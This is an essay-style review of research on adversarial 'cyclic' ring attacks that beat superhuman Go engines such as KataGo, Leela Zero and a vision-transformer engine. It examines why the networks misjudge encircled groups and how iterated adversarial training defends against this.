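A rough calculation shows how little KataGo would gain from counting such rings exactly. For each position, training penalises the network by $-1.5\ln p$, where *p* is the probability it gave to the player who went on to win. If it gave the ring's owner 99 per cent and the owner lost, the penalty is 1.5 × 4.6, or about 6.9. Errors in predicting who will own each point add a smaller penalty, about 0.8 for a ring of forty stones on a full-sized board at the same 99 per cent. A network that counted correctly and gave the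 right result 99 per cent would avoid nearly all of this, about 7.7 per position.

Now suppose that a misjudged ring appears in one game in a thousand, stays on the board for a fifth of the game, and is lost half the time. The average saving per training position is

$$0.001\times 0.2\times 0.5\times 7.7\approx 0.0008$$

The network could save as much by raising the probability it gives the eventual winner from 70 to 70.04 per cent in every position. Even if the network misjudged the ring throughout the game and lost it every time, the saving would be about 0.008, equivalent to a rise from 70 to 70.4 per cent. Only the rate of one in a thousand comes from Wu, who gives it as an upper limit. The other figures are assumptions, and half is probably generous because the attacker also misjudges the ring in self-play.

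Rarity is at most part of the explanation. Wu's main run in 2019 produced 241 million training positions from 4.2 million games. If a ring mattered in one game in a thousand and affected a fifth of the positions in each, the network would have seen about 48,000 such positions from 4,200 games. A person needs far fewer examples. The argument also requires the exact count to be much harder for the network to learn than the running count, which Wu also claims. To avoid counting twice, the network would have to label its totals with where each liberty came from or which part of the loop they had covered. It would have to learn this separately in layer after layer, because its layers don't share weights, and this would use capacity that could improve its play in ordinary games.

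Wu's early experience with extra training fits this account. When a few tenths of a per cent of KataGo's training games were set to start from positions containing rings, its evaluations of many such positions changed dramatically within two months. Such a small addition should have made little difference if rings had already been that common in self-play.

### Breaking the ring

The best evidence that loops matter comes from Wu's comparison of three kinds of position that differ in little else. In the first, a black group surrounds a white one and links back to itself. In the other two, the white group is just as surrounded, but the black stones don't form a loop because White has cut them diagonally, as at corner 9 above. KataGo consistently had trouble with the first kind and none with the other two. The result was the same whether most of the black group's liberties were on the outside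 or shared with the white stones inside.

These comparisons answer an objection in *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that a faulty liberty count probably doesn't fully explain the misjudgment, because KataGo solves simpler life-and-death problems in which a group has inner liberties. Wu replied that this supports his view, because if the engine handles inner liberties well without a large loop but fails with one, the loop must cause the failure.

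Wang and colleagues built their own matched pairs of boards. In one pair, constructed by hand, two neighbouring stones swap colours. This breaks the ring without changing the score, any group's liberties or status, or the best next moves. In another pair, taken from a real game, recolouring one stone breaks the ring and changes the score by at most one point. In both pairs the ring is dead whether or not it is closed, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards in each pair very differently.

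We would not expect this from an engine that counts liberties exactly and judges life correctly, or from one whose errors are random. The pairs are therefore good evidence for a blind spot that depends on the loop itself. They are weaker evidence for the running count, because we would expect the same results under any explanation in which closing the loop makes the group seem safer.

Alternatively, the network could have learned that the stones of a closed ring are usually safe, because in ordinary games a player who completely surrounds a small group often kills it and lives in the space it occupied. A network that relied on this pattern instead of counting would misjudge a doomed ring too, and would judge it correctly when a single stone broke the loop. Wu's proposal also explains why a convolutional network would have trouble with loops, but the results from the edited boards fit both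 explanations.

### Where the difference appears inside the network

Wang and colleagues also compared the network's activations on these boards. They ran the network without search, so any difference had to come from the network.

Wang and colleagues first gave one ring position to nine saved versions of KataGo: the version they had attacked, four earlier ones and four later ones. The last two had trained on some games that started from ring positions. All nine versions produced similar activations up to about layer 11. After that, the most recent version began to diverge from the attacked version, clearly from about layer 16 and strongly from layers 21 and 22. The versions without the extra training stayed much closer to the attacked version. Wang and colleagues conclude that the extra training probably changed the early layers little, and that the misjudgement arises later.

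They then compared single channels in the version they had attacked and the most recent one. They saw little difference at layer 25, but at layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed strongly. The same channels stood out when they ran the original network on a ring and on the matching board with the ring broken. So extra training on rings and breaking the ring by hand had a similar effect on the same few channels.

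Two more comparisons make a coincidence less likely. When the ring was alive, closing it changed the same channels, but less strongly. In a control pair, where the ring was already broken on both boards, moving a stone had no unusual effect on those channels. The channels therefore respond to the closed loop rather than to any change in the stones.

But these channels seem to represent a general evaluation, such as which side is winning, rather than liberty counts. A count passed along a chain should appear on the stones of that chain, but these channels changed over the whole board, and their sign depended on whose turn it was. A block that pools information from the whole board could spread such an evaluation to every point at once. Any miscount would then occur in an earlier layer. Wang and colleagues say that the channels at layer 26 may not be the root cause, since larger differences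 between the versions begin several layers before.

The timing is compatible with Wu's account, since by layer 26 information can have moved about fifty points, far enough to go round most rings. It also fits other accounts, because any method of detecting a large loop needs many layers to connect its opposite sides.

### Where the hypothesis falls short

Wu said he was more than 70 per cent confident in the general explanation, that a convolutional network's training includes too few large rings for it to learn a method that handles them, but said the details of the count might be wrong.

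A miscount of liberties alone would not explain the error, because KataGo's input gives the exact count for any chain with one, two or three liberties. If miscounting were the only fault, KataGo's estimate should fall once the ring was down to three, but it often collapses only one move before the capture. A low count doesn't by itself mean a group is in danger, since many groups finish the game safely with two liberties, which are their two eyes. So KataGo must be overrating something besides the number of liberties, and eyes are an obvious candidate. If information about a ring's only eye arrived from both directions, the network could count it twice, and a group with two eyes is alive however few other liberties it has. This would explain the late collapse better, but it goes beyond what Wu proposed, and the published experiments don't test it.

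Rings that are not single chains cause another problem. The Go expert on Wang's team saw KataGo misjudge a ring that still had one stone missing. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on a specially trained version of KataGo in which the ring contains bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones facing each other across a one-point gap. The opponent can't cut it, because a move on one point of the gap leaves the other free to connect. The attacker threatens to cut one of these joints, the engine connects it, and the attacker captures the whole ring on the next move. Before the engine connected the joint, the ring had a gap there, so no total could have gone all the way round along touching stones.

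Wu's account could still be right if the totals also pass across gaps that the opponent cannot cut. Strong play requires the network to treat the stones on either side of such a gap as connected. But that extension would make the hypothesis harder to test, because whether a group forms a loop would depend on which stones the network treats as connected, and nobody can tell that from the board alone.

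It is also unclear how much convolution contributes to these errors. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two ten-block networks on the same million games by strong human players. (Neither Wu on the team is David Wu, KataGo's author.) One network was purely convolutional, and the other used attention in three of its blocks, which let it relate any two points on the board directly, however far apart. The researchers tested both on 24 games in which Wang's adversary had played for a ring. They had each network predict who would own the stones, on a scale from −1 to 1, and measured the average squared error. They also had each network play 720 games against the adversary from openings that already contained a ring.

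| | Purely convolutional | With three attention blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error in judging rings | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Games in which the attack succeeded | 70.4% | 23.9% |

This result is expected if the difficulty of moving information across the board contributes to the error. But a network that gave every stone an even chance would have a squared error of 1, so the predictions of the network with attention had only improved from confidently wrong to about as good as chance. That network was also stronger in general, which may explain some of its extra wins. Convolution cannot be the whole cause, because Tseng and colleagues found that an engine built on attention without the usual convolutional layers also loses to ring attacks.

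None of this work traces the engine's computation. In the discussion under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Haoxing Du mentioned that a group of researchers had looked into a related problem about liberty counting but hadn't got very far. Du, who had studied ladders in Leela Zero, thought it would probably not be hard to get a rough idea of why the attack works. No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have traced the circuit.

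Existing methods could test the running count directly. A researcher could fit a linear probe for liberty counts above three, using only chains without large loops, and then apply it to rings. If Wu is right about the details, the probe should read about double the true number or more on a closed ring, and drop to the true number when a single stone breaks the loop. If the network has only learned that rings are usually safe, the probe should read the right number in both cases while the ownership prediction stays wrong. To check whether the network uses this count, the researcher would have to overwrite the suspect activations with those from the broken ring, as Du did with ladders, and see whether KataGo moves to save its stones.

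## Is the error one engine's, or shared by a class of learners?

Most of the evidence so far comes from KataGo. If KataGo alone misjudged rings, that would reveal little about what capable learners converge on. If separately trained engines all misjudge them, the cause must be something the engines share, which then has to be identified.

The error could belong to one saved version of KataGo, to KataGo throughout its training, to every engine with a certain kind of network, or to every engine that learns in a certain way. In each case, a different group of engines should judge rings correctly.

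| Where the error lies | Engines that should judge rings correctly |
|---|---|
| One checkpoint | Earlier and later versions of the same engine |
| One engine | Separately trained engines of similar design |
| One architecture | Engines that train the same way with a different kind of network |
| One way of training | Engines with the same kind of network that learn in another way |

Researchers can test these predictions by running an existing attack against another engine, or by giving that engine a position with a ring and reading its evaluation. The attack is less likely to expose the error, because the adversary must create a ring before the engine can misjudge it. If an engine misjudges nine rings in ten but the adversary builds one in only 4 per cent of games, the adversary wins at most 3.6 per cent of games. A low win rate therefore doesn't show that the engine evaluates rings correctly.

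### Between versions of KataGo

Wang and colleagues conclude that some of KataGo's vulnerabilities are specific to particular checkpoints. They found that adversaries trained against an early checkpoint did poorly against later ones, while the finished cyclic adversary beat the later checkpoints but did poorly against the early one.

The team's Go expert studied games from the stage when the adversary was attacking large groups short of liberties, most of which were not rings. The early checkpoint often survived because it made many defensive moves when it was far ahead, including unnecessary ones, and some of these happened to save the group. Its survival therefore doesn't mean it judged groups better. Human beginners also make unnecessary defensive moves when they cannot tell whether a group needs defending.

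Networks can share a weakness even when an attack that exploits it doesn't transfer between them, and a later attack on KataGo shows this even more clearly. Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary that tricks KataGo into giving away two stones in a position where the repetition rule then stops it from recapturing. This "gift" attack won 91 per cent of games against KataGo's December 2023 network with 512 visits, but none against the 2022 network, even with only four visits. David Wu examined older networks and found that they misjudge the same positions. The adversary had probably learned how to steer only one network into them.

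### Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and others

Wang and colleagues ran the cyclic adversary, without retraining it, against two engines that other teams had trained. Both engines searched enough to beat a superhuman setting of KataGo in most games.

| Engine | Search per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | up to 40,000 visits | 132 | 8 (6.1%) |
| ELF OpenGo | 80,000 visits | 142 | 5 (3.5%) |

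With so few wins, the true win rates could be from about 3 to 12 per cent against Leela Zero and 1 to 8 per cent against ELF OpenGo. Both ranges are far below the adversary's 97 per cent against KataGo with 4,096 visits, which one reader took as a sign that only KataGo had the problem.

A member of Wang's team answered in the discussion under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* by converting the result into a rating. On the Elo scale, a player who wins a share *p* of games is weaker than the opponent by

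$$400\,\log_{10}\frac{1-p}{p}$$

points. For *p* = 0.035 this is about 580. Anyone who beat the world's top-ranked human that often would have a rating of about 3,250, which would place them among the best 250 players in the world. ELF OpenGo is stronger than any human, so a 3.5 per cent win rate against it should require at least the skill of a top professional. But the adversary loses to novices. A player 2,400 points weaker than the opponent should win about one game in a million, and the gap between a novice and ELF OpenGo is probably larger than that.

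The adversary's wins therefore need another explanation. According to the team member, the adversary used the cyclic exploit in every game it won against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo. This rules out general skill as the cause and makes an unrelated bug unlikely.

Several things could explain why the adversary didn't win more often. Its search used KataGo's network to predict the opponent's replies, so Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo kept making moves it had not predicted, though the team was unsure whether an accurate model would have helped. David Wu suggested that differences in engines' styles may make a ring easier or harder to build. A commenter with long experience of Go, writing under *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*, said the adversary had memorised particular sequences for setting up the ring, and regarded the exploits against the various engines as essentially the same.

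These explanations all concern how a game reaches the ring. Wu tested whether engines misjudge a ring once it is on the board, by giving test positions directly to Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent copy of AlphaZero. He reported that all three massively misjudged rings, as KataGo does. He gave no figures, so his report doesn't show how the size of the error varies between them.

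Human players also transfer the attack better than the adversary does, since they can adapt their setup to the opponent. Kellin Pelrine beat Leela Zero, which had 100,000 visits per move, with the same plan used in the wins against KataGo. The inner group was in place by move 61. Pelrine then passed up a safe connecting move to try to surround the ring, and had succeeded by move 156. Leela Zero could still have saved the ring by capturing one of the groups around it, but it did not and resigned at move 199.

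Wang and colleagues report that others have used the attack successfully against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, the open-source engine Sai, and FineArt, a closed-source engine from the Chinese company Tencent. The evidence for Golaxy, another closed-source Chinese engine, is weaker. It comes from a video of test positions that KataGo, Golaxy and FineArt all misjudge, a result Wang's team had not confirmed when it cited the video in 2023.

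These results make an error confined to KataGo very unlikely. They also rule out the hand-coded information in KataGo's input as the cause, because Leela Zero's network misjudges rings too, and it isn't given liberty counts. But the engines are not fully independent. The open-source ones all follow AlphaZero's design, FineArt and Golaxy probably do too, and all of them combine convolutional networks with self-play.

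### A Go engine built on a transformer

Tseng and colleagues separated these two factors by training an engine through self-play without KataGo's convolutional layers. They replaced the main body of the network with a *vision transformer*, a design developed for images. The transformer divides the board into patches of two by two points and connects them by attention, so information can cross a large ring in a single step. They kept KataGo's inputs and output layers.

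Nobody had previously trained a strong Go engine built on a transformer. Tseng and colleagues began with a four-layer network, which was quick to run, then moved to eight layers and then sixteen. Each larger network learned first from games the smaller ones had played and then from its own. Training took 563 processor-days, excluding the extra time added by an inefficient setting. All the training games came from transformers playing themselves, so the engine could not have picked up the error by imitating a convolutional engine.

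The transformer learned more slowly than a convolutional network and needed more search to reach the same strength. Its estimated rating was 3,863 with 32,768 visits per move, just below the highest human rating ever reached, and 3,974 with 65,536 visits. These estimates, like KataGo's, depend on a chain of results between programs, so the team also tested the engine against people. A version that ran 64 searches in parallel, which is faster but slightly weaker, reached ninth place on the KGS server. It also won two of three games against professionals, beating Yilun Yang and splitting two games with Ryan Li.

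The original cyclic adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5 per cent of its games against the transformer with 512 visits. The transformer isn't superhuman at that setting, but it is much too strong to lose to a novice in ordinary play. Tseng and colleagues then retrained the adversary against the transformer for 409 processor-days. The new version won 78 per cent of its games against the transformer with 65,536 visits, although it had never faced more than 2,048 in training. The retraining alone took almost three quarters as much computation as training the transformer.

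The team's web page *Vision transformer* describes a typical game. The adversary claims the centre at move 17 and has its inner group in place by move 49. The transformer takes until move 248 to complete the ring around that group. It captures the group at move 255, but the adversary plays back into the empty space and builds another. By move 283 the ring cannot be saved, and the adversary captures it at move 335. The adversary's stones stay low around the edges throughout, as they usually did against KataGo, but the board is more crowded than in those games and the groups inside the ring tend to be smaller.

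Pelrine also beat the transformer, and found it the easiest engine in that study to attack. He planned to give the stones surrounding the ring plenty of liberties, so that the transformer would have to detect the danger early. It did not, and after move 208 it could no longer save the ring.

Tseng and colleagues also trained a small convolutional engine by the same procedure for comparison. The adversary retrained against the transformer often beat this engine too, so the weakness it exploited is not peculiar to transformers. Both engines became vulnerable early in training, and the weakness showed no sign of fading. As they grew stronger at ordinary Go, they lost more often to the original adversary. They could have acquired the faulty judgement along with their other skills, or, like KataGo's early checkpoint, they could at first have saved their groups with unnecessary defensive moves.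 At equal strength the transformer may have been slightly more robust, since the convolutional engine became vulnerable at a lower level of play.

### What the transformer rules out

The adversary regularly beat the transformer even on 13×13 boards, which is close to the smallest size on which the original adversary beat KataGo. This is some evidence against the idea that the transformer loses because sixteen layers are too few. Judging a ring may take many steps of computation, and a deeper transformer might manage it, but if depth were the problem, smaller boards should help because there is less to process.

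The team also built an 11×11 position by hand in which Black is winning. With 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9 per cent chance of winning, averaged over ten trials. Changing the colour of one stone broke the ring, and the estimate fell to 1.7 per cent. With 2,048 visits, the transformer evaluated the original position correctly, giving White 6.5 per cent. Breaking the ring corrects KataGo's evaluations in the same way. Tseng and colleagues doubt that a slightly deeper transformer would do better, but they do not rule out that a much deeper one, or some other design, might.

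The experiment shows that an engine can misjudge rings without convolutional layers, but not that the error arises in the same way in both kinds of network. Wu's proposal, that the network adds up liberties as it passes totals from stone to stone, was based on how convolution works, and he said before the experiment that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better. A transformer could learn a similar running count, because nothing forces it to use its long-range connections to count liberties. The two kinds of network could also fail on rings for different reasons. A common cause is the simpler explanation, since both fail on very similar positions and one adversary works to some extent on both, but nobody has compared what the two networks compute.

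Tseng and colleagues say two possible causes remain, AlphaZero-style training and deep learning in general. On their account, an engine that only plays itself has little incentive to explore unusual positions and can settle on a way of judging groups that fails badly on rings.

Ju, Wu and colleagues compared their hybrid network with a convolutional network. Both learned from human games rather than self-play, and both lost to ring attacks, though the hybrid lost less often. If a network can acquire the error from human games, self-play isn't necessary either.

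A broader possible explanation is that the training games contain too few large endangered rings to do much to correct the error. Such rings are very rare in both human games and self-play. But people also learn from games with few rings, and a club player who knows the capture rule can trace a finger around the group and count each liberty once. A network has to work out the answer in a fixed number of layers, using a procedure learned from examples. Existing experiments haven't separated the effect of the training examples from the effect of this way of computing.

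### Ladders and the Flying Dagger

Rings are not the first weakness that Go engines have shared. Wang and colleagues list several others, largely from conversations with David Wu.

Engines of many kinds misread ladders, which a beginner can solve by following the zigzag across the board. The problem is worst early in training, but some engines still have it with thousands of visits per move. KataGo avoids it because its input marks which ladders work. Engines also sometimes miss that a very large group is one move from capture, which an intermediate player would see at once. KataGo's liberty maps reduce this problem.

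The "Flying Dagger", named after the Chinese professional Mi Yuting, is a corner opening sequence with many branches, some of which require one unusual move to avoid falling behind. Early versions of KataGo played it badly until its developer added positions from the sequence to the training games. Tseng's team did not have those positions, and its transformer developed a similar weakness. Ryan Li played the Flying Dagger in his first game against the transformer, gained a large advantage and won. He agreed to avoid it in the second game, which the transformer won by four points.

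The Flying Dagger is a useful comparison because two separately trained engines with different networks showed the same weakness, though the cause need not be a faulty concept. The Flying Dagger is notoriously difficult for people too. Engines may share a weakness simply because a position is hard, in which case it reveals little about how they represent the game. Rings are different because the engines fail at a task that people find easy.

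Wang and colleagues constructed another position that is easy for people. Black has several disconnected columns of stones and needs to join them all to capture a large white group. If White plays between two columns, Black must join those two immediately; otherwise Black can join any pair. Anyone who understands this rule can win, but Black has to follow it for many moves without a mistake. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40 per cent of the games.

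Ladders, rings and these columns each have a short rule that a person can apply one step at a time, over a long distance or many moves. The engines handle short cases well but become unreliable as the chain of steps grows. Wang and colleagues consider the ring the most serious known flaw, because no other wins so reliably against a deep search without depending on an exact sequence of moves.

### A one-line rule that self-play struggles to learn

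Outside Go, the clearest example of a short rule that self-play has trouble learning comes from Nim. Two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

A person can play Nim perfectly with one rule. Write the size of each heap in binary and count the ones in each column. If every column has an even number of ones, the player to move loses against perfect play, and otherwise that player can win. With heaps of 3, 5 and 7, the columns look like this:

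```
3 = 0 1 1
5 = 1 0 1
7 = 1 1 1
```

The first two columns contain two ones each, and the last contains three. The player to move should therefore take one counter from the heap of 7, which turns the last row into 1 1 0 and makes every column even. Whatever the opponent does next changes exactly one row, so it makes at least one column odd again, and the first player can always restore the balance. In symbols, the player to move is losing exactly when

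$$h_1 \oplus h_2 \oplus \dots \oplus h_k = 0$$

where the *h*'s are the heap sizes and ⊕ adds binary numbers column by column without carrying.

The *parity* of a count, meaning whether it is odd or even, is unusually hard to learn from examples. If the digits are random, someone who knows all but one of them still has only a 50% chance of guessing the parity. A learner therefore can't start with a rough version and improve it, because any version that leaves out a digit does no better than chance. In the language of natural latents, the information is completely synergistic, which means it exists only in all the digits together.

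Self-play also makes learning harder. Early in training both sides play almost at random, so the player who was losing in a given position often goes on to win, and the program learns the wrong label for that position. *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) cites theoretical results that even a modest share of wrong labels can reduce a parity learner to guessing on strings of moderate length. Zhou and Riis tested this with an AlphaZero-style program they built for Nim. It had significant difficulty learning the game, especially on larger boards.

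A follow-up paper, *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023), explains why the same problem matters less in chess and Go. Some positions in those games also depend on parity, but an engine can often find the best move by searching, even if its network cannot compute the parity. In Nim, the network must learn the rule perfectly. Capturing races seem to fall in between, because search corrects a miscounted race when the capture is a few moves away, but the cyclic adversary wins by delaying the capture further.

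Nim is only a partial parallel to Go. Few people would discover the binary rule by playing, so a program that fails to find it has not missed something that comes easily to humans. The failures also differ because parity has no good approximation, so the network has trouble learning anything useful on a large board, while a Go engine can become superhuman with a close approximation of liberty counts or life. In both games, a rule that a person can write down briefly can still be hard for a network to learn through self-play, so the simplicity of a human rule is a poor guide to what such a learner will find.

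There is less evidence from chess so far. Timbers and colleagues failed to beat a fully trained chess engine, but their adversary may never have won a game to learn from, so such engines could still have a comparable weakness.

### Neither engine-specific nor correct

The misjudged ring fits neither "natural abstraction" nor "engine error" well. Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, MiniGo and a transformer all make the same kind of mistake, so the error is shared rather than specific to one engine. But the rings they rate as safe are dead by the rules of the game, so these engines haven't learned the correct concept of a live group.

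This shared error complicates the usual argument for natural abstractions, in which agreement between separately trained learners counts as evidence that a concept comes from the world. A researcher who compared these engines only with one another would see that they agree about rings, and might conclude that they had all discovered the same fact about Go. The researcher would need the rules, or a human player, to see that the engines are wrong. Agreement is evidence of a natural abstraction only if the learners differ enough that their common design and training could not have produced it. The Go engines differ in their code, their inputs and, in one case, the type of network, but they all learned from games in which rings hardly ever mattered.

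It is also unclear how closely the engines' errors match. They all misjudge large rings, but no published comparison has tested them on the same few hundred rings to see whether they fail on the same ones. The cyclic adversary may transfer poorly entirely because it has trouble building rings against unfamiliar opponents. Or each engine may use a slightly different proxy for "live group", so that their errors only partly overlap.

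## Does further training turn the approximation into the concept?

In 2023, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* left open two possibilities. KataGo might almost have the concepts of liberties and live groups, with "one or two bugs" that extra training could remove. Or it might have "a huge field of miscalibrations", in which case someone could always train another adversary with a new exploit.

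Training the engine on the rings that beat it, and then retraining the adversary against it, can help distinguish these explanations. If the engine had only a bug or two, the retrained adversary should fail, or at least need far more training. If the engine has errors everywhere, the adversary should find some unrelated method. If the adversary won with a slightly different ring, that would mean the engine had learned to handle the earlier rings but not what they have in common.

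One commenter on the essay expected such training to bring the network much closer to the natural concept. Another thought the attacker and defender might keep adapting to each other forever. The engine would learn to treat rings in the top left as dangerous, the adversary would switch to the top right, and the engine would forget the first lesson while learning the second.

### KataGo's own defence

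David Wu had already begun the first such test. Tseng and colleagues report that, starting in December 2022, 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games began from hand-written positions based on the adversary's rings. Players online then found other kinds of ring, which were added to the training, and the share grew to a few tenths of a per cent. KataGo still plays both sides in these games, but because the ring is there from the start, the network trains on how such fights end without needing an opponent that can set one up. After two months, Wu wrote in a comment on the essay that the network was still improving, though some kinds of ring seemed harder to learn than others.

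The original adversary's win rate fell sharply only after several hundred million training steps. By December 2023 that adversary no longer won at all, but retrained adversaries did. Wang and colleagues trained the first of these, and Tseng and colleagues trained the next two.

| KataGo network | Adversary's wins, 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins, 65,536 visits | Adversary's extra training, in processor-days |
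|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no ring training | 97% | – | 2,223 (from random weights) |
| May 2023 | 47% | – | 1,155 |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 1,098 |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 293 |

The rising win rates don't show that KataGo's defence was getting worse. The adversary trained against the May 2024 network also won 35 per cent of games against the December 2023 network with 65,536 visits, more than the adversary trained against that network did. Tseng and colleagues guess that the earlier adversary had settled by chance on a narrow kind of ring that was hard to improve. The win rates therefore depend partly on how lucky each adversary was in training.

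In February 2024, Wu added positions from the attacks on the December 2023 network to KataGo's training. By May, the adversary that had won 65 per cent of games was winning 3 per cent. The next adversary needed only 293 processor-days of extra training, less than 1 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

The successful rings differed in ways that hardly matter to a human player. The December 2023 adversary nearly always built the same shape inside the ring, perhaps because KataGo's training had left fewer rings that the adversary could exploit. The May 2024 adversary built a larger, oblong ring. In both cases, the group inside the ring had few liberties and could not gain more, so an amateur could have stopped the attack by capturing it.

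KataGo had seen plenty of examples by the May 2024 network. It had generated about 1.26 billion training positions since December 2022. Even at the initial share of 0.08 per cent, about a million of them would have come from games that started with a ring, if those games were of ordinary length.

The team's web page *Positional adversarial training* describes games in which Pelrine tried both attacks by hand against the December 2023 network. The attack with the fixed inner shape failed more than 20 times against KataGo with 512 visits. Pelrine then won by making a move that filled a liberty of the ring and threatened to cut off some stones attached to it. Connecting those stones would have lost the whole ring, and KataGo gave them up. It could still have saved the ring on its next move by capturing part of the inner group, but it played elsewhere. The attack with the larger ring was much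 easier, and Pelrine used it to beat KataGo with 4,096 visits on his third attempt. KataGo's training had therefore made one kind of ring quite hard for a human to exploit, but had given much less protection against the other.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-written positions cover only the rings that somebody has thought of. Tseng and colleagues therefore built their own defence by having the engine play against an adversary that kept changing its attack. They started with the June 2022 network and the original adversary, then alternated between training the engine to beat the current adversary and training the adversary to win again.

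During training, 18 per cent of the engine's games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play. A self-play game provides training data from both sides, so the games against the adversary supplied about 10 per cent of the data. In preliminary experiments, raising that share to 20 per cent or more often weakened the engine's ordinary play.

| Round | Processor-days for the engine to beat the previous adversary | Processor-days to train the new adversary | What the new adversary did |
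|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | Put a small live group inside the ring and led the engine to make an eye |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | Made the inner group very large |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | Moved the ring closer to the centre, with less regular shapes |
| 4–6 | 58 | 2,361 | Let the engine invade its territory and cut off a small group there |
| 7–8 | 52 | 799 | Built an inner group containing kos (repeating captures) |
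| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | Built a small inner group around a diamond of four stones |

Each defence worked against the attack it was meant for. With 256 visits, the engine quickly learned to win more than 95 per cent of its games against the current adversary. It rarely won all of them, although the adversaries play ordinary Go badly, and it stayed vulnerable when it searched very little. It also kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds, which the commenter had predicted it would forget how to do. This may be because Tseng and colleagues had unintentionally kept all the earlier games in its training data.

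The new adversaries usually won again, at least against an engine that searched little. Those from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly once the engine had 16 visits or more. The round 9 adversary later beat every version of the engine, even with 4,096 visits, so the earlier adversaries probably did poorly because they had become stuck refining a weaker attack, not because the engine was robust at those stages.

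Humans see all of these as the same attack. A player who can defend against one ring could almost certainly defend against the others, and the changes make the task no harder. But changing the group inside the ring could make the engine lose a position it had handled well. Tseng and colleagues conclude that what the network learns about one variant does not carry over smoothly to the next. They infer this from game results, which don't show how the network represents each variant.

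After nine rounds, the final engine lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the adversaries it had trained against. Tseng and colleagues then tested it against three adversaries that were not used in its training.

| New adversary | Starting point | Wins, 512 visits | Wins, 4,096 visits | Wins, 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 9 | The round 8 adversary | – | 59% | 42% |
| "Atari" | An early version of the original adversary, before it used rings | 81% | 4% | – |
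| "Stalling" | The original cyclic adversary | 91% | 5% | – |

The full training of these adversaries took about 26, 5 and 9 per cent as much computation as the final engine, if the engine's total includes the computation used to train the adversaries it trained against.

The atari adversary won with the bamboo joints described earlier. At its starting point, it had not yet learned to build rings, and it never played against the engine's intermediate versions. It ended up with a ring attack anyway, so rings were still among the easier weaknesses to find after the engine's nine rounds of training against them.

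The stalling adversary passes on its first few turns. In one game on the team's web page *Iterated adversarial training*, it does not place a stone until move 9. The team is unsure what the passes achieve, since the network's input includes only the last five moves. The adversary then builds an inner group much like those of the original adversary, which the engine had trained against from the first round.

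Extra search almost eliminated the atari and stalling attacks, an improvement on the undefended engine, but this does not show that the engine is safe at high visit counts. The round 9 adversary won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits without training against more than 512. Tseng and colleagues also recall that the original adversary made little progress for a few hundred processor-days, then suddenly found an attack that worked against deep search.

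Some of what the engine learned carried over to rings it had not trained on. Over the first four rounds, it became steadily better at beating the adversary that Tseng and colleagues had trained against KataGo's December 2023 network, but then it stopped improving. The engine also shared some of its weakness with the December 2023 network, although the two had learned about rings from different examples. The round 9 adversary won 36 per cent of its games against that network with 4,096 visits, without ever having trained against it.

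The defence also weakened the engine in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, it was about 107 Elo points below the network it started from, though still far stronger than any human.

### The gift attack

The gift adversary exploits a weakness that does not involve rings. It won most of its games against KataGo's December 2023 network with 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues started its training from the same early version as the atari adversary's, and it needed about 6 per cent as much training as KataGo.

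The attack depends on the rule against repeating a board position. KataGo has one stone that the adversary could capture, and adds a second stone beside it for no good reason. The adversary captures both with a single move. KataGo would normally capture the adversary's new stone in return, but the rule forbids this because it would restore the board to how it was before KataGo added the second stone. The adversary therefore gets another move there and can use it to bring a dead group back to life.

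In a game on *Positional adversarial training*, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at 98 per cent by move 24. At move 206 it first offers two stones, which does no harm yet, and it makes similar offers over the following moves. The adversary makes an eye at move 263 and needs one more to save its group. KataGo offers two stones again at move 344, the adversary takes them, and two moves later the group has its second eye. KataGo stays ahead until move 366, when it makes the same mistake on the other side of the board.

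KataGo's input includes a map of the moves that the repetition rule forbids. But the rule does not yet forbid the recapture when KataGo offers the stones, so the network has to predict that it will. Even without the rule, the offer would gain nothing.

Wu describes this as a straightforward blind spot two or three moves deep that affects both the network's policy and its value estimate. Which version of the repetition rule is in force rarely matters, and similar shapes appear in ordinary games where the gift is harmless. When he changed the version of the rule in the dangerous positions, the network's predictions stayed the same. His best guess is that the network has overgeneralised from the harmless cases and not learned the one arrangement in which the rule decides the result.

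On this reading, the gift attack and the ring attack have a similar cause, since in both the network has learned something that works in nearly every game but fails in a rare kind of position. Search affects them differently. The danger in a gift is only a few moves away, and the adversary's win rate drops sharply once KataGo has more than 1,024 visits, whereas an attacker can arrange a ring so that KataGo has to detect the danger many moves before the capture. Pelrine made the gift attack work against KataGo without search but failed at 256 and 512 visits. KataGo has to search the area enough to choose the gift but not enough to find what follows, which is hard for a human to arrange.

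After Wu added positions from the attack to the training, the gift adversary lost all 200 of its games against the May 2024 network with 512 visits.

### A few errors or a whole field of them

Wang's and Tseng's teams trained fifteen adversaries against versions of KataGo that had already been trained on rings, and fourteen of them attacked rings. This suggests a small number of bugs, since a huge field of equally serious errors should produce more varied attacks. But thirteen of the fourteen started from an adversary that already attacked rings, so training gave them little incentive to find another attack. Only the atari and gift adversaries started without a ring attack. The atari adversary found rings and the gift adversary found gifts, but two adversaries are far too few to estimate how many other weaknesses remain.

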